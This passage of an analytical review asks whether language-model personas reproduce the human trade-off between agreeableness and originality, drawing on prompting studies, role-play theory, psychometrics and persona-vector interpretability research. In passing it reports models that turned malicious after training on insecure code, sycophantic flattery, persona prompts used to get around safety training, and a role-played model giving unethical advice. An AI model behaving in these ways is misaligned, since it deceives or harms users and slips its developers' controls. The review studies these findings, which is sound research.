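| Extraversion | 50.9 / 49.7 | 60.0 / 61.1 | 47.5 / 60.2 |
| Neuroticism | 42.0 / 54.7 | 58.7 / 61.2 | 36.9 / 57.5 |

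Conscientious personas did better than careless ones under all three methods, and calm personas did better than anxious ones. Li and colleagues point out that studies of people find the same pattern. The supervised fine-tuning results are more persuasive because the training dialogues were social conversations rather than arithmetic lessons, and the gaps of a few points are believable. Agreeableness fits the pattern less well because its advantage reverses under preference optimization. Openness made little difference outside mathematics, even though more open people tend to reason better. This exception matters here because openness was the trait associated with higher divergent-thinking scores in McCrae's sample.

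Some of the prompted results look more like caricature than human psychology. On a set of school mathematics problems, the model solved 80.6% with no persona, 89.4% when prompted for low neuroticism and 26.0% when prompted for high neuroticism. Worry may distract people from arithmetic, but surely not that much. Prompting for high extraversion left the score at 80.8%, but prompting for low extraversion cut it to 33.5%, even though introverted people can do arithmetic. With the low-extraversion prompt, the model may have written down too little of its working to reach the right answer, which would mean it was imitating a silent character rather than an introvert.

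### Behaviour and stereotype

These results point to the main objection to the imitation argument. Human text includes what agreeable people write, but also what others write about them in jokes, job references and descriptions of minor characters in novels. A prompt that names the trait probably resembles writing about agreeable people more than writing by them, because agreeable people seldom call themselves agreeable. The model may therefore reproduce the link between agreeableness and originality that people believe in, which can differ from the link that psychologists measure.

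In the clerk example, the difference lies in P(writer | persona). Suppose that 30% of real clerks are inventive but only 5% of the clerks in books and anecdotes are. A model that has learned from this text gives a rare use 6% of the time, instead of the 11% it would give with the real proportion, and the effect of the prompt more than doubles. The error can also go the other way. If writers favor inventive clerks, so that 60% of the clerks in the text are inventive, the chance of a rare use rises to 17%, which is higher than with no persona at all.

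Some evidence suggests that models exaggerate human patterns. Serapio-García and colleagues had four models write social media posts under their trait prompts, then used separate software to judge personality from the posts. These judgements correlated with the models' questionnaire scores at 0.67 on average, compared with 0.38 in earlier research on people. The researchers rightly count this as a success for their method, but it also means that personality was easier to judge from the personas' posts than from real people's. The correlation between openness and creative self-image was also higher in models. It was at least 0.59 in the larger PaLM and Llama 2 models, compared with a pooled human figure of 0.47 in Karwowski and Lebuda's meta-analysis. Neither comparison is exact, because the personas and the human samples did not vary to the same degree.

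Serapio-García and colleagues suggest that bias in the training data may tie certain views to certain personalities. In one of their examples, a persona with extremely low openness wrote posts with conservative political views. But their adjectives for low openness include "socially conservative", so the model may simply have followed the prompt. Using openness to test originality would raise the same problem. The adjectives for high openness include "creative" and "imaginative", so an openness prompt that raised originality would show little about whether the model inherited the link from human text. Agreeableness and conscientiousness would make a fairer test because their adjectives include no such words.

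A model might also have learned the opposite of the trade-off, a link between agreeableness and greater creativity. "Agreeable", "conscientious" and "creative" are all compliments, and people who praise someone for one quality often praise them for others. A model that learned this habit would associate good qualities with one another, much as supervisors do under the halo effect, and an agreeable persona would then be more creative. This would produce the inflated correlation between agreeableness and conscientiousness. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of the field, reports that more advanced models usually score high on both openness and agreeableness and low on neuroticism, a pattern the same habit would produce.

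Better information about the persona may reduce the problem. *Generative Personality Simulation via Theory-Informed Structured Interview* (2025) replaced short persona descriptions with interviews designed to bring out personality, and found that the simulated respondents then varied in ways closer to real people. An interview gives the model an individual's own words to continue, so it relies less on a general type. The developer in the original comparison, however, adds only a few sentences about being compliant, so the model still relies heavily on the type.

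### What the view predicts for originality

If models copy the measured behaviour of people, a persona's personality traits should have only small effects on originality. Suppose "extremely agreeable" and "extremely disagreeable" personas stand three standard deviations above and below the human average in agreeableness. At the illustrative correlation of -0.10, the agreeable persona should be only 0.6 standard deviations less original. Conscientiousness should make almost no difference to how original a persona's uses for a brick are, because McCrae found no consistent relation between conscientiousness and performance on such tasks.

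The view also predicts that context will matter, because the model conditions on the whole prompt. A conscientious painter should be less original than a careless one, but a conscientious worker at a firm that rewards new ideas should be at least as original as a careless colleague. A model that lowered its originality by the same amount in both settings would be responding to the word "conscientious" rather than imitating people. Other traits in the persona may matter too. *Diverse Minds, Divided Networks?* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) found that in simulated social networks of language-model agents, raising openness increased polarization when the agents were disagreeable and reduced it when they were agreeable.

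Finally, the drop in originality should be similar in models pretrained on similar text, whatever their post-training. It should also appear in untuned models, once researchers find a way to elicit personas from them. If the drop varied widely with the post-training method, human text would be an unlikely source.

The stereotype version is harder to test, because a large drop, a small drop or a rise in originality would each fit some stereotype. Researchers would first have to measure the stereotype. They could ask people to guess how many unusual uses for a brick an agreeable person would think of, or count how often published descriptions of agreeable characters also call them imaginative. If the models' results then matched these figures more closely than they matched real people's results, the models would have inherited the trade-off from human opinion about agreeable people.

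## The view that a model has no single temperament for the trade-off to belong to

The imitation argument traces a persona's behaviour to correlations in human text. Its opponents point out that one model can write as a considerate nurse in one conversation and as a rude landlord in the next. If neither character is the model's own, "the model's agreeableness" has no single value, and there is nothing for originality to trade off against. They also argue that, even if a model has traits of its own, a correlation across different people does not show what happens when one system changes, and a questionnaire written for people may not measure a trait in a model at all.

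### Traits belong to the character

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, compare a chatbot to a performer playing a part. The developer's hidden instructions work like the opening of a play script that introduces a helpful assistant, and the model continues the script with what such a character would plausibly say. "Friendly" and "polite" therefore describe the assistant character, just as "jealous" describes Othello rather than the actor playing him. When a user turns the conversation into a love story, the most likely continuation may come from a different character. Shanahan and colleagues use this idea to explain reports from February 2023 that Microsoft's Bing chatbot had told a user it loved them.

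The comparison with an actor is imperfect, because an actor usually studies one character before going on stage. A model starts from a short description that fits many characters and narrows the range as the text grows. Shanahan and colleagues illustrate this with the game of 20 questions. A human player thinks of an object, say a teapot, and answers yes-or-no questions about it. A model writes each answer to fit the earlier ones without having settled on an object. If the guesser gives up, the model may name a teapot. If the guesser regenerates that reply, the model may name a vase, which fits the earlier answers equally well.

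On this account, personality works the same way. The prompt "You are an agreeable assistant" fits a timid clerk, a cheerful nurse and a soft-spoken inventor. None of these characters is fixed before the model starts writing, so if asked for uses for a brick, the model may answer like the clerk on one run and like the inventor on the next.

The account also casts doubt on one explanation of the human trade-off, that agreeable employees have original ideas but keep them to themselves. A model that answers straight away has no ideas that it is holding back. If a user asked which uses for a brick it had left out, it would make some up on the spot. Shanahan and colleagues note an exception, that a model can record something in a hidden monologue before it replies. Many current models write out such reasoning, so an agreeable persona could in principle think of grinding the brick into pigment and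 then leave that idea out of the reply.

Shanahan and colleagues borrowed much of their vocabulary from "Simulators", an essay the pseudonymous writer janus wrote in September 2022, shortly before the release of ChatGPT. Scott Alexander's summary, *Janus' Simulators*, relates the essay to an older debate about whether an advanced AI should pursue a goal by itself, carry out orders or only answer questions. Janus argued that models like GPT fit none of these descriptions and are closer to the laws of physics, which govern the movements of rocks and of people with quite different values but have no values themselves. In janus's terms, the model is the simulator and the characters it produces are "simulacra".

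Shanahan and colleagues conclude that a model has no authentic voice behind its characters. A user who coaxes abuse out of a chatbot shows that the model can play an abusive character, but does not reveal its real nature. By the same reasoning, a polite reply does not show that the model itself is agreeable.

They also point out that the simulator can do at least everything that its characters can do between them. Any originality lost to a persona prompt would therefore return when the prompt was removed. A manager who has hired only compliant people cannot use the ideas of the applicants she turned away, but a developer whose compliant persona gives dull answers can delete a few sentences from the prompt. The model that listed ten things to build may then suggest the pigment.

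One reply is that the distinction between model and character makes no difference to users. Shanahan and colleagues concede something similar about harm. If a chatbot with access to email tricks someone into sending money, the victim still loses the money even if the chatbot was only playing a role. Likewise, a dull persona will give users dull suggestions for as long as it stays in the system prompt. The reply is right about these consequences, and they are a good reason to measure how original each persona is. But it provides no evidence that the agreeable personas are the dull ones.

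### Differences between people and changes within one person

The statistical argument does not depend on role-play. Borsboom and Haslbeck (2024), in *Integrating Intra- and Interindividual Phenomena in Psychological Theories*, illustrate it with typing. People who type faster make fewer errors, because skilled typists are both quick and accurate, but a typist who is forced to hurry makes more. The relationship between speed and errors across people is thus the reverse of the one within a person. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox, and *Nonergodicity and Simpson's paradox in neurocognitive dynamics of cognitive control* gives the trade-off between speed and accuracy as an example from psychology.

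An invented example shows how the same thing could happen with agreeableness and originality. Dev, Ella and Finn each take both tests on two days. On one day, each of them is 0.5 points less agreeable and 0.25 points less original than usual. On the other, each is more agreeable and more original than usual by the same amounts. The first number in each cell is agreeableness and the second is originality.

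| Person | Usual level | Less agreeable day | More agreeable day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dev | 2, 6 | 1.5, 5.75 | 2.5, 6.25 |
| Ella | 3, 5 | 2.5, 4.75 | 3.5, 5.25 |
| Finn | 4, 4 | 3.5, 3.75 | 4.5, 4.25 |

The slope is the change in originality for each extra point of agreeableness. Between people it is -1, because usual originality falls from 6 to 4 as usual agreeableness rises from 2 to 4. Within each person it is +0.5. A single line fitted to all six observations would have a slope of about -0.59.

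That pooled slope is a weighted average of the other two:

pooled slope = w × (slope between people) + (1 − w) × (slope within people)

Here w is the share of the variation in agreeableness that comes from differences between people's usual levels. The six agreeableness scores average 3, and their squared distances from 3 add up to 5.5. Differences between usual levels account for 4 of this, and day-to-day changes for the other 1.5. The pooled slope is therefore (4 × -1 + 1.5 × 0.5) / 5.5, or about -0.59.

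Testing more people would not solve the problem. A survey that tested a million people like these once each would estimate the slope of -0.59 very precisely, but that slope would still have the wrong sign for predicting what happens when Dev has a more agreeable day.

The manager is choosing between people, so she needs the between-person slope. If she hires Finn instead of Dev, she gains 2 points of agreeableness and loses 2 points of originality. A developer who rewrites a prompt is changing the behavior of a single model, so the within-person slope is the relevant one. If the within-person line continued that far, making Dev 2 points more agreeable would raise his originality by 1 point. Studies of scientists, consultants and students compare people with one another, so they estimate the slope the manager needs but not the one relevant to the developer.

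The figures for different people do not determine the slope within each person, which could just as easily be -0.5 or -3 without changing the three usual levels. The example therefore does not show that agreeableness makes a person more original.

*Ergodic Subspace Analysis* explains that the two relations can differ when two kinds of performance depend on one limited resource. People with plenty of the resource do well at both, but a person who uses more of it for one has less left for the other. A model with a limit on answer length is in a similar position, because every sentence of reassurance takes up room that could have gone to another use for a brick. An agreeable prompt could then lower a model's total originality score without lowering its average per idea, even if agreeable people were no less original than others.

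### When a correlation between people applies to one person

Psychologists have worked out when the two relations can be expected to match. According to Borsboom and Haslbeck, Molenaar argued in a 2004 manifesto that the process has to be ergodic, a term from thermodynamics. Hamaker and Schuurman (2025), in *Ergodicity in psychology*, explain the two conditions for this:

- The process is stationary, meaning that its averages and correlations do not change over time.
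- The process is homogeneous, meaning that every person has the same averages and correlations.

Dev, Ella and Finn respond to an agreeable day in the same way, but their usual levels differ, so they are not homogeneous. Hamaker and Schuurman give a similar example, in which everyone feels less anxious after a drink but people who drink more are more anxious than people who drink less. Strictly speaking, no personality trait can be homogeneous, because a tendency counts as a trait only if people differ in it. Molenaar and Campbell conclude in *The new person-specific paradigm in psychology* that analyses of differences between people rarely provide information about an individual.

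A process that fails these conditions does not always produce a reversal. *Person, Population, Mechanism* summarises research by Fisher and colleagues in which fear and avoidance correlated only positively across people. The correlations within individuals varied much more. One subgroup showed no correlation, and a few people seemed more likely to approach a situation when they were afraid of it. A developer who relied on the correlation across people would have been right about only some individuals.

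*The theoretical status of latent variables* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2003) explains why the mistake is easy to make. Its example is the sentence "If Einstein had been less intelligent, he would have scored lower on the test." The data behind that sentence compare Einstein with other people, so they support only the claim that a less intelligent person, tested in his place, would have scored lower. But the sentence sounds as if it describes a cause inside Einstein. "If Anna were more agreeable, she would think of fewer unusual uses for a brick" has the same flaw.

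They contrast intelligence with height. Platform shoes would let Einstein reach the upper shelves of a library just as a taller person could, so the two are interchangeable for that purpose, but not for others. Taller people are usually heavier, and *Ergodic Subspace Analysis* notes that a growing child gains height and weight together, whereas platform shoes add height but hardly any weight. The relation between height and weight within one person therefore depends on what caused the change in height. A persona prompt that raises a model's agreeableness score might work like growth, also changing whatever usually accompanies agreeableness, or like the shoes, raising the score but changing little else.

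Comparisons between people can still help us understand individuals. Borsboom and Haslbeck point out that the evidence that smoking causes cancer rests largely on differences between people. They argue that such evidence narrows down which theories about individuals could be true, even though the correlations do not apply directly to individuals. In *What is causal about individual differences?*, Borsboom discusses a related objection that Weinberger raised to the 2003 paper. Weinberger claimed that if an unobserved quantity such as a trait is a cause at all, it must be a cause within each individual. If he is right and agreeableness does lower originality, it does so within particular people.

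But the same cause would also have to exist in the model. We can learn about individuals by comparing smokers with non-smokers because smoke damages different people's lungs in much the same way. The proposed causes of the human trade-off have no counterpart in a language model, so the main remaining candidate is imitation of human text.

### Whether the questionnaire measures the same thing

The arguments so far assume that trait scores measure a model's traits. Lin (2027) questions this assumption in *From Prompts to Constructs*, a review for the *Annual Review of Psychology*. Lin argues that researchers validate a particular interpretation of a questionnaire's scores, so they need new evidence when the respondent is a language model. A clinical thermometer works well on patients, but in boiling water it stops at its highest mark every time, which reveals little about the water. A model's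 personality scores could likewise be consistent but reveal little about the model.

Psychologists already check for this problem when they compare groups such as speakers of different languages. *Position* (2025) describes measurement invariance, which means that a test's items measure the same thing in both groups. If it holds, respondents with the same level of a trait tend to give the same answers, whichever group they belong to. If it does not, a difference in scores may come from the questionnaire rather than the trait.

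In the usual statistical model, the answer to each item has three parts:

answer = intercept + loading × trait level + noise

The intercept is the average answer at a trait level of zero, and the loading is how strongly the answer responds to the trait. Suppose an item has an intercept of 1 and a loading of 0.8 in people. Someone with a trait level of 3 will average 1 + 0.8 × 3 = 3.4 on it. Now suppose a model tends to agree with whatever it reads, which raises the intercept to 2. With the same trait level, the model will average 4.4, and a researcher who used the human formula would estimate its trait level at 4.25 instead of 3.

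This error would do little harm in a study of the trade-off. If the model's answers are 1 point too high under every prompt, the gap between the agreeable and the disagreeable prompt stays the same. A different loading is more serious, because the answers may then respond to the trait much more weakly than they do in people, or not at all. *Position* mentions a less strict standard, metric invariance, which requires only equal loadings.

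In the first of two experiments in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2023) compared models without assigned personas to 1,015,342 people who had answered a 50-item Big Five questionnaire online. The models agreed with opposite items, both those describing an extrovert and those describing an introvert. Full agreement scores 5 points on an extrovert item and 1 point on an introvert item, which is scored in reverse. The average is 3, so the model looks moderately extroverted only because it agreed with both.

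In their other experiment, Sühr and colleagues gave models a newer questionnaire, the BFI-2, with and without personas. They presented each item either in a fresh conversation or in one containing the earlier items and answers. The BFI-2 was not measurement invariant between people and models, and they concluded that its scores are not a valid measure of a model's personality.

This seems to conflict with the results of Serapio-García and colleagues, who found that larger post-trained models did well on most of their tests. Both results could be correct, because those tests did not check whether each item relates to the trait as it does in people, which measurement invariance requires. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) describes two studies, one by Sühr and colleagues, that looked for clusters among models' answers to personality questionnaires and found arbitrary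 ones that did not correspond to the traits found in people.

Poor results on questionnaires do not prove that models lack traits. Lin describes work by Lee and colleagues, who added detailed scenarios in which the model had to choose what to do. The models' traits then correlated in ways that made theoretical sense. For example, agreeableness correlated strongly and negatively with the "Dark Triad" of narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy. The poor results may therefore be partly due to how researchers ask the questions.

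Originality is easier to measure than agreeableness here, because a rarity score depends only on the answers. A developer can count rare uses for a brick under two prompts without assuming that the model has any inner trait. The difficulty comes when she describes a drop as the human trade-off. Lin's "dual-validity framework" is useful for separating such claims. It combines the standards that psychologists use to decide what a score means with those that experimenters use to decide whether one thing caused another, and it requires more evidence for more ambitious claims. For an agreeable prompt, the requirements would be roughly as follows:

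| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| The prompt makes answers less original | Reliable originality scores, and a drop that does not come from the prompt's length or format |
| An agreeable persona is less original | Also, evidence that the persona behaves agreeably outside the questionnaire |
| The persona reproduces the human trade-off | Also, a match with human data that holds across prompts and tasks |
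| The trade-off has the same cause as in people | Also, evidence about the processes inside the model |

The requirement in the second row is harder to meet than it looks, because a persona's behaviour can contradict its label. Lin describes simulations of Milgram's obedience experiments, in which an experimenter orders the participant to give electric shocks to a "learner". Models with a highly agreeable persona disobeyed much earlier than models with no personality prompt, and many stopped before the learner showed any distress. Agreeableness includes both being considerate of others and going along with them, which conflict in this setting. A developer who wrote "agreeable" in the prompt to get compliance might make the model less compliant.

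### Personas and models as populations

Defenders of the imitation argument can accept the statistics and still reject the conclusion. A prompt such as "You are an extremely agreeable person" may lead the model to write as someone else rather than make an existing character more agreeable. The developer has then replaced one character, Dev, with another, Finn, even though the weights are the same, so a correlation between people becomes relevant again.

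An experiment by Gui and Toubia, which Lin describes, suggests that models read prompts in this way. The researchers had a model simulate whether customers would buy a product at different prices. When the price was $8 instead of $5, the model inferred that competitors' prices and past prices had changed too. As a result, simulated customers were at first more likely to buy as the price rose. A model may similarly read "agreeable" and infer the rest of a person who fits the word. Li and colleagues' results are consistent with this, since their prompts for one trait also changed others.

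A prompt's wording may therefore affect whether it resembles a change within a person or a swap between people. "You are in a more accommodating mood than usual today" describes a temporary change in the same character, while "You are an extremely agreeable person" describes a new character. If a model had learned to imitate a population like Dev, Ella and Finn, the mood prompt would raise originality and the character prompt would lower it. A developer's instruction to "be compliant" could act as either kind of prompt. Researchers could test the effect of wording by giving the same model both kinds of prompt and scoring the originality of the uses it suggests for a brick.

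Different models can also form a population. Suppose researchers tested a hundred models and found that the more agreeable ones were less original. A company choosing which model to license could use this result just as the manager uses a correlation among applicants. But the result would not predict how a new system prompt would change any one of those models.

Researchers disagree about whether to treat a model as an individual or as a population. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* treats each model as an individual, whereas Serapio-García and colleagues treated each one as a population of simulated respondents. Lin argues that neither treatment is quite right. A model's answers all come from the same weights, so counting 1,000 of them as 1,000 participants makes the results look more precise than they are. A correlation across personas can still be real and useful,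 but it describes the characters one model produces, and another model might produce different ones.

A model may contain a population of personas, so the human trade-off could appear there. But findings about people can't be applied directly to models, because the human correlation predicts a persona's originality only if traits vary together across the model's characters as they do across people. Studies of people can't establish whether they do, and models have so far reproduced some human correlations but not others. Anyone who wants to know whether a compliant prompt reduces originality has to test that prompt on that model.

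The role-play account is less convincing for the chatbots that most people use. Shanahan and colleagues wrote mainly about models before post-training. They say that the effect of further training on their account is unclear, and that the distinction between the simulator and its characters may start to break down. The claim that a model has no character of its own is easier to believe of a model that will continue any text in any voice than of a chatbot that returns to the same helpful assistant unless someone asks for another character.

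## The view that the trained default character works like a temperament

A user who asks a chatbot for uses for a brick usually doesn't request a persona, such as a pirate or an auditor, so the reply comes from the default character, which the next user will meet as well. Defenders of a middle position accept that a prompt can replace this character, but they argue that it has dispositions for as long as it is in place. Circumstances change how people behave too. A talkative woman falls silent at a funeral, but her friends still call her talkative because she starts chatting again afterwards. If a model returns to one character whenever nothing pushes it towards another, "this assistant is agreeable" can be true of that character, and premise 2 holds for it.

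What a model writes about itself is weak evidence for such a claim. Interpretability research, which studies the numbers inside a model while it runs, provides better evidence.

### What post-training does to the character

In what Marks and colleagues call the persona selection model, post-training selects the Assistant from the many characters a model has already learned to simulate, then refines the Assistant's personality, preferences and beliefs. Each reply that developers reinforce is evidence about who the Assistant is, so training on a reply makes the Assistant more like a character who would give it.

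The account explains some otherwise strange results. Researchers trained models to write insecure code in response to simple programming requests, and the models then expressed a wish to harm people. Someone who slips security holes into another person's program is probably malicious, so training the models to do this also strengthened malice. When researchers rewrote the prompts so that the user asked for insecure code, the same training no longer had this broad effect, because the models were now following instructions.

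The same reasoning applies to compliance. Suppose the training text leaves a model uncertain among four kinds of assistant, and developers reinforce replies that follow the user's instructions exactly. In this invented example, dutiful characters write such replies 90% of the time and careless ones 30%.

| Kind of character | Before training | After one reply | After many replies |
|---|---|---|---|
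| Dutiful and inventive | 20% | 33% | 50% |
| Dutiful and conventional | 20% | 33% | 50% |
| Careless and inventive | 40% | 22% | 0% |
| Careless and conventional | 20% | 11% | 0% |

The inventive share falls from 60% to 56% after one reply and eventually to 50%, although none of the replies had anything to do with inventiveness, because two-thirds of the careless characters were inventive at the start, compared with half of the dutiful ones. A correlation found across people could enter a single default character in this way. Developers could prevent this by reinforcing replies that followed the instructions in an unusual way, which would reduce the share of conventional characters too.

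Marks and colleagues support their account with evidence that post-trained models reuse internal patterns from the first stage of training. In GPT-4o, for example, one pattern largely controlled the harmful behaviour that followed narrow training of this kind. The same pattern was active when the model read quotations from morally questionable characters. Marks and colleagues caution that reused patterns may be easier for researchers to find than new ones, which would make the evidence look stronger than it is.

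Marks and colleagues also leave open whether the Assistant accounts for everything a model does. When a user asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 3 + 5 = 8, it answered that this was incorrect and, a line later, that it was correct. They think the model was trying to portray a consistent character and did it badly. That may be right, but their account is difficult to test if it can explain every inconsistency as a poor portrayal.

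### How researchers find a trait inside a model

Each layer of a language model turns text into a long list of numbers, called activations. A list of numbers can be treated as a point in space, and the step from one point to another has a direction. In 2025, Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced "persona vectors", which are directions that correspond to character traits. One of their traits was sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them even when they are wrong. Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *PERSONA*, applied the same procedure to the high and low ends of each Big Five trait:

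1. A strong language model reads a description of a trait, such as "compassionate". It writes five pairs of system prompts, one to bring out the trait and one to suppress it, along with forty questions and a scoring guide.
2. The model under study answers half of the questions with both kinds of prompt while the researchers record its activations.
3. The researchers average the activations for each kind of prompt and subtract one average from the other. The difference is the persona vector.

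They can then steer the model by adding the vector to its activations as it writes:

new activations = old activations + strength × vector

Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. If the activations average (3, 1) with the compassionate prompts and (1, 2) with the opposite prompts, subtracting the second average from the first gives the vector (2, -1). Adding this vector at half strength to an activation of (2, 2) gives (3, 1.5), which is closer to the compassionate average. This doesn't change the weights, and the user's prompt doesn't have to mention compassion. A negative strength pushes the model away from compassion.

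Feng and colleagues had another language model read answers to the remaining questions and score from 0 to 100 how strongly they showed each trait. These are five of the ten results:

| Vector | Strength -1 | No steering | Strength +1 | Strength +2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependable | 68.9 | 93.5 | 93.7 | 92.7 |
| Careless | 0.7 | 2.8 | 83.8 | 96.2 |
| Compassionate | 71.8 | 90.8 | 95.9 | 97.1 |
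| Self-interested | 4.8 | 7.7 | 12.6 | 20.8 |
| Inventive | 42.3 | 63.3 | 88.4 | 96.1 |

The column without steering in effect describes the default character, which is highly dependable and compassionate but only moderately inventive. Judge models from three companies gave very similar scores. However, the inventive score measures an attitude, because the trait description it is based on mentions valuing novelty and preferring unconventional approaches. An answer can express both without containing any rare ideas.

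Feng and colleagues attribute the low scores for self-interest to safety training. If they are right, the default character resists pressure, much as a temperament does. But developers don't want careless assistants either, and the careless vector raised the carelessness score from 2.8 to 83.8. Alternatively, the model may have hardly behaved selfishly even when prompted to, which would have produced a weak vector. The effect of steering also depends heavily on the layer. In a Qwen model with seven billion weights, the careless vector produced a score of 84.4 at layer 20 but only 15.6 at layer 15 and 17.5 at layer 25.

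According to Marks and colleagues, Chen's team found that training data, system prompts and examples within a conversation could all strengthen or weaken a persona vector. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes how developers can monitor these vectors and subtract one to suppress a trait that further training has introduced by accident. The finding that training and prompting can act on the same vectors supports the middle position. It suggests that a default character's agreeableness and a prompted persona's are the same kind of thing inside the model and differ mainly in how long they last.

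### Where the default character lies

Lu and colleagues used a similar method to map whole characters in three models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They discarded the answers in which a model had failed to play its role, then averaged the activations from the rest to get a vector for each role. To find the main differences between roles, they used principal component analysis, which identifies the directions along which a set of points varies most. Depending on the model, it took between 4 and 19 directions to account for 70% of the variation.

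The leading direction was nearly the same in all three models, with evaluators, reviewers and consultants at one end and bards, ghosts and bohemians at the other. The default character was near the professional end, only 3% of the way in from the most extreme role. On each of the next nine directions it was much nearer the middle, at least 27% of the way in from either extreme. So the default character differs from the other roles mainly along the leading direction. Lu and colleagues defined the Assistant Axis to capture this difference, calculating it by subtracting the average activations of the fully played roles from those of the default character.

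Repeating the analysis with 240 traits in place of the roles gave a leading direction that ran from traits such as flippant, mercurial and bitter to traits such as conscientious, methodical and calm. The models' default characters still differed somewhat. Llama's was closest to traits such as patient and diplomatic, and Gemma's to calm and methodical.

In Gemma and Qwen, the poet was among the roles least similar to the default character. This distance may reflect a difference in style rather than a lack of imagination in the default character, since Llama and Gemma wrote mystical, poetic prose when the researchers pushed them far from the default. A poetic style doesn't make an idea more original, and using a brick to build a wall is just as ordinary in a poem as in a plain sentence.

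To test how firmly the models kept to the default character, Lu and colleagues had other language models play users in 100 conversations on each of four subjects, with up to 15 turns per conversation. The models stayed close to the default when coding, and mostly did so in conversations about writing. Emotional disclosures, philosophical conversations about AI and requests for a particular author's voice drew them away from it. A user who asks for a story told by a bitter old sailor may therefore not be getting the default character's ideas.

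A model's position on the axis depended mainly on the user's latest message, which accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation. In one conversation, Qwen was prompted to play a broker of inside information and gave unethical advice. After several ordinary requests for explanations, its activations returned to the default range. It then refused to help obtain a fake passport in half of the reruns, although it had answered the earlier unethical questions every time. This return resembles the talkative woman's return to chatting, but her temperament does not depend mainly on the last thing someone said to her. Lu and colleagues conclude that post-training ties models only loosely to their default character.

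Lu and colleagues also tested activation capping, which holds a model closer to its default character by stopping its activations from falling below a set level on the Assistant Axis. In Qwen and Llama, it cut harmful answers by nearly 60% on prompts that used personas to get around safety training, without lowering overall performance on tests of instruction-following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. They did not test originality, so it is unclear whether holding a model near its default character makes it produce fewer unusual ideas. Their three models were also not at the frontier and did no extended reasoning before answering, so the map of personas may differ in the systems most people use now.

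### Whether moving one trait moves others

A developer who makes the default character more compliant needs to know whether its other traits will move too. One way to estimate this is to compute the cosine similarity between the persona vectors for two traits. The similarity is 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and -1 if they point in opposite directions. At a similarity of 0.4, moving the model ten steps along one vector also moves it four steps along the other.

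Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2025), in *Activation-Space Personality Steering*, calculated this for every pair of Big Five traits. Their main model was Llama 3 8B. The table shows four of their figures alongside the human correlations that Li and colleagues reported in *BIG5-CHAT*.

| Pair of traits | Similarity of directions in the model | Correlation in people |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness and openness | 0.37 | 0.26 |
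| Conscientiousness and openness | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| Agreeableness and conscientiousness | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| Extraversion and openness | 0.68 | 0.17 |

The two columns measure different things, so only their signs and rough pattern are comparable. In the model, the directions for agreeableness and conscientiousness both point partly towards openness. Steering the model to be more agreeable or more conscientious should therefore make it slightly more open, the opposite of what the trade-off suggests. Openness differs from originality, but it was the trait that correlated with divergent thinking in McCrae's sample.

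There are reasons to be cautious about these figures. Bhandari and colleagues recorded the activations while the model read dialogues from *BIG5-CHAT*. If the agreeable speakers in those dialogues also sound curious, the directions for agreeableness and openness will overlap whatever the model's own character is like. The neuroticism direction pointed away from those of the other four traits, at -0.41 to -0.55, as it would if the model mainly distinguished attractive characters from unattractive ones. The researchers also scored each steered model only on the trait they were steering, so they did not check whether making the model more agreeable made its answers more open.

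Other researchers describe the traits as more independent. Feng and colleagues call their vectors approximately orthogonal (nearly at right angles), although the vectors for "nervous" and "careless" overlapped. *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) found little overlap between Big Five directions derived by regression, which finds the direction that best predicts each trait score.

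The choice of method may partly explain this disagreement. Subtracting averages keeps everything that differs between agreeable and disagreeable text, including any curiosity that comes with agreeableness. Regression can discard the shared part if it does not help predict the score, so the resulting direction may be good for detecting a trait but poor for changing it. *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (2026) reports that linear directions in earlier work on the Big Five detected traits well but were weaker at steering. When Bhandari and colleagues forced their directions to be at right angles, steering became much less effective. Some of what changes a model's behaviour therefore seems to be common to several traits, which would make it hard to change one alone.

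Prompting gives a weaker hint of the same thing. Serapio-García and colleagues found that models followed instructions about all five traits at once less closely than instructions about a single trait. This could be because the traits are linked, or because a longer list of instructions is harder to follow.

People who worry about compliant assistants are concerned more with flattery than with general agreeableness. In *Sycophancy as compositions of Atomic Psychometric Traits*, Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2025) compared a sycophancy direction with directions for the six traits of HEXACO, a description of personality that adds honesty-humility to traits much like the Big Five. They had proposed several combinations of traits that could produce flattery. One was forgiveness and fearfulness with low creativity, since they reasoned that someone who thinks of few alternatives will find it easier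 to agree.

Jain and colleagues' preliminary results come from four small models with 0.5 to 3 billion weights. Sycophancy overlapped most with extraversion and had little or no overlap with openness or conscientiousness. This doesn't support the route through low creativity, although they haven't yet measured creativity separately from the rest of openness. Sycophancy also overlapped with honesty-humility, which is odd because HEXACO describes people who score low on that trait as the flatterers. Jain and colleagues suggest that modesty explains this overlap, but it could also mean that the directions partly reflect polite wording.

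People's impressions of chatbots show a similar pattern. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), ratings of a chatbot's sycophancy correlated at 0.47 with ratings of its agreeableness but had no reliable relation to ratings of its openness.

An experiment by Lu and colleagues produced the result that looks most like the trade-off. They took the Assistant Axis from post-trained versions of Gemma and Llama and used it to steer the versions without post-training, which completed sentences beginning "I would describe myself as". Steering towards the Assistant produced more words for agreeableness, such as "friendly" and "kind", in both models. In Llama it also produced fewer words for openness, such as "creative" and "curious". In Gemma it instead produced fewer words for extraversion and neuroticism.

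Premise 3 would predict the Llama result, but the counting method could also have produced it. The researchers counted only the first three traits in each completion. If a completion begins "kind, friendly and helpful", "creative" is not counted, even if the model would have added it next.

None of these studies measured the overlap between a direction for compliance and a direction for having original ideas. If openness is used as a stand-in for originality, its measured overlap is slightly positive with agreeableness and close to zero with flattery.

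### Whether it matters that developers chose the character

A critic could say that calling Claude agreeable only describes a design decision, like the colour of a car. Developers choose an assistant's character and can retrain it if they dislike the result, whereas a person's temperament arises from genes and experience. Anthropic's *persona selection model*, a short summary of the account by Marks and colleagues, acknowledges that the company trains Claude to respond warmly and to have good character.

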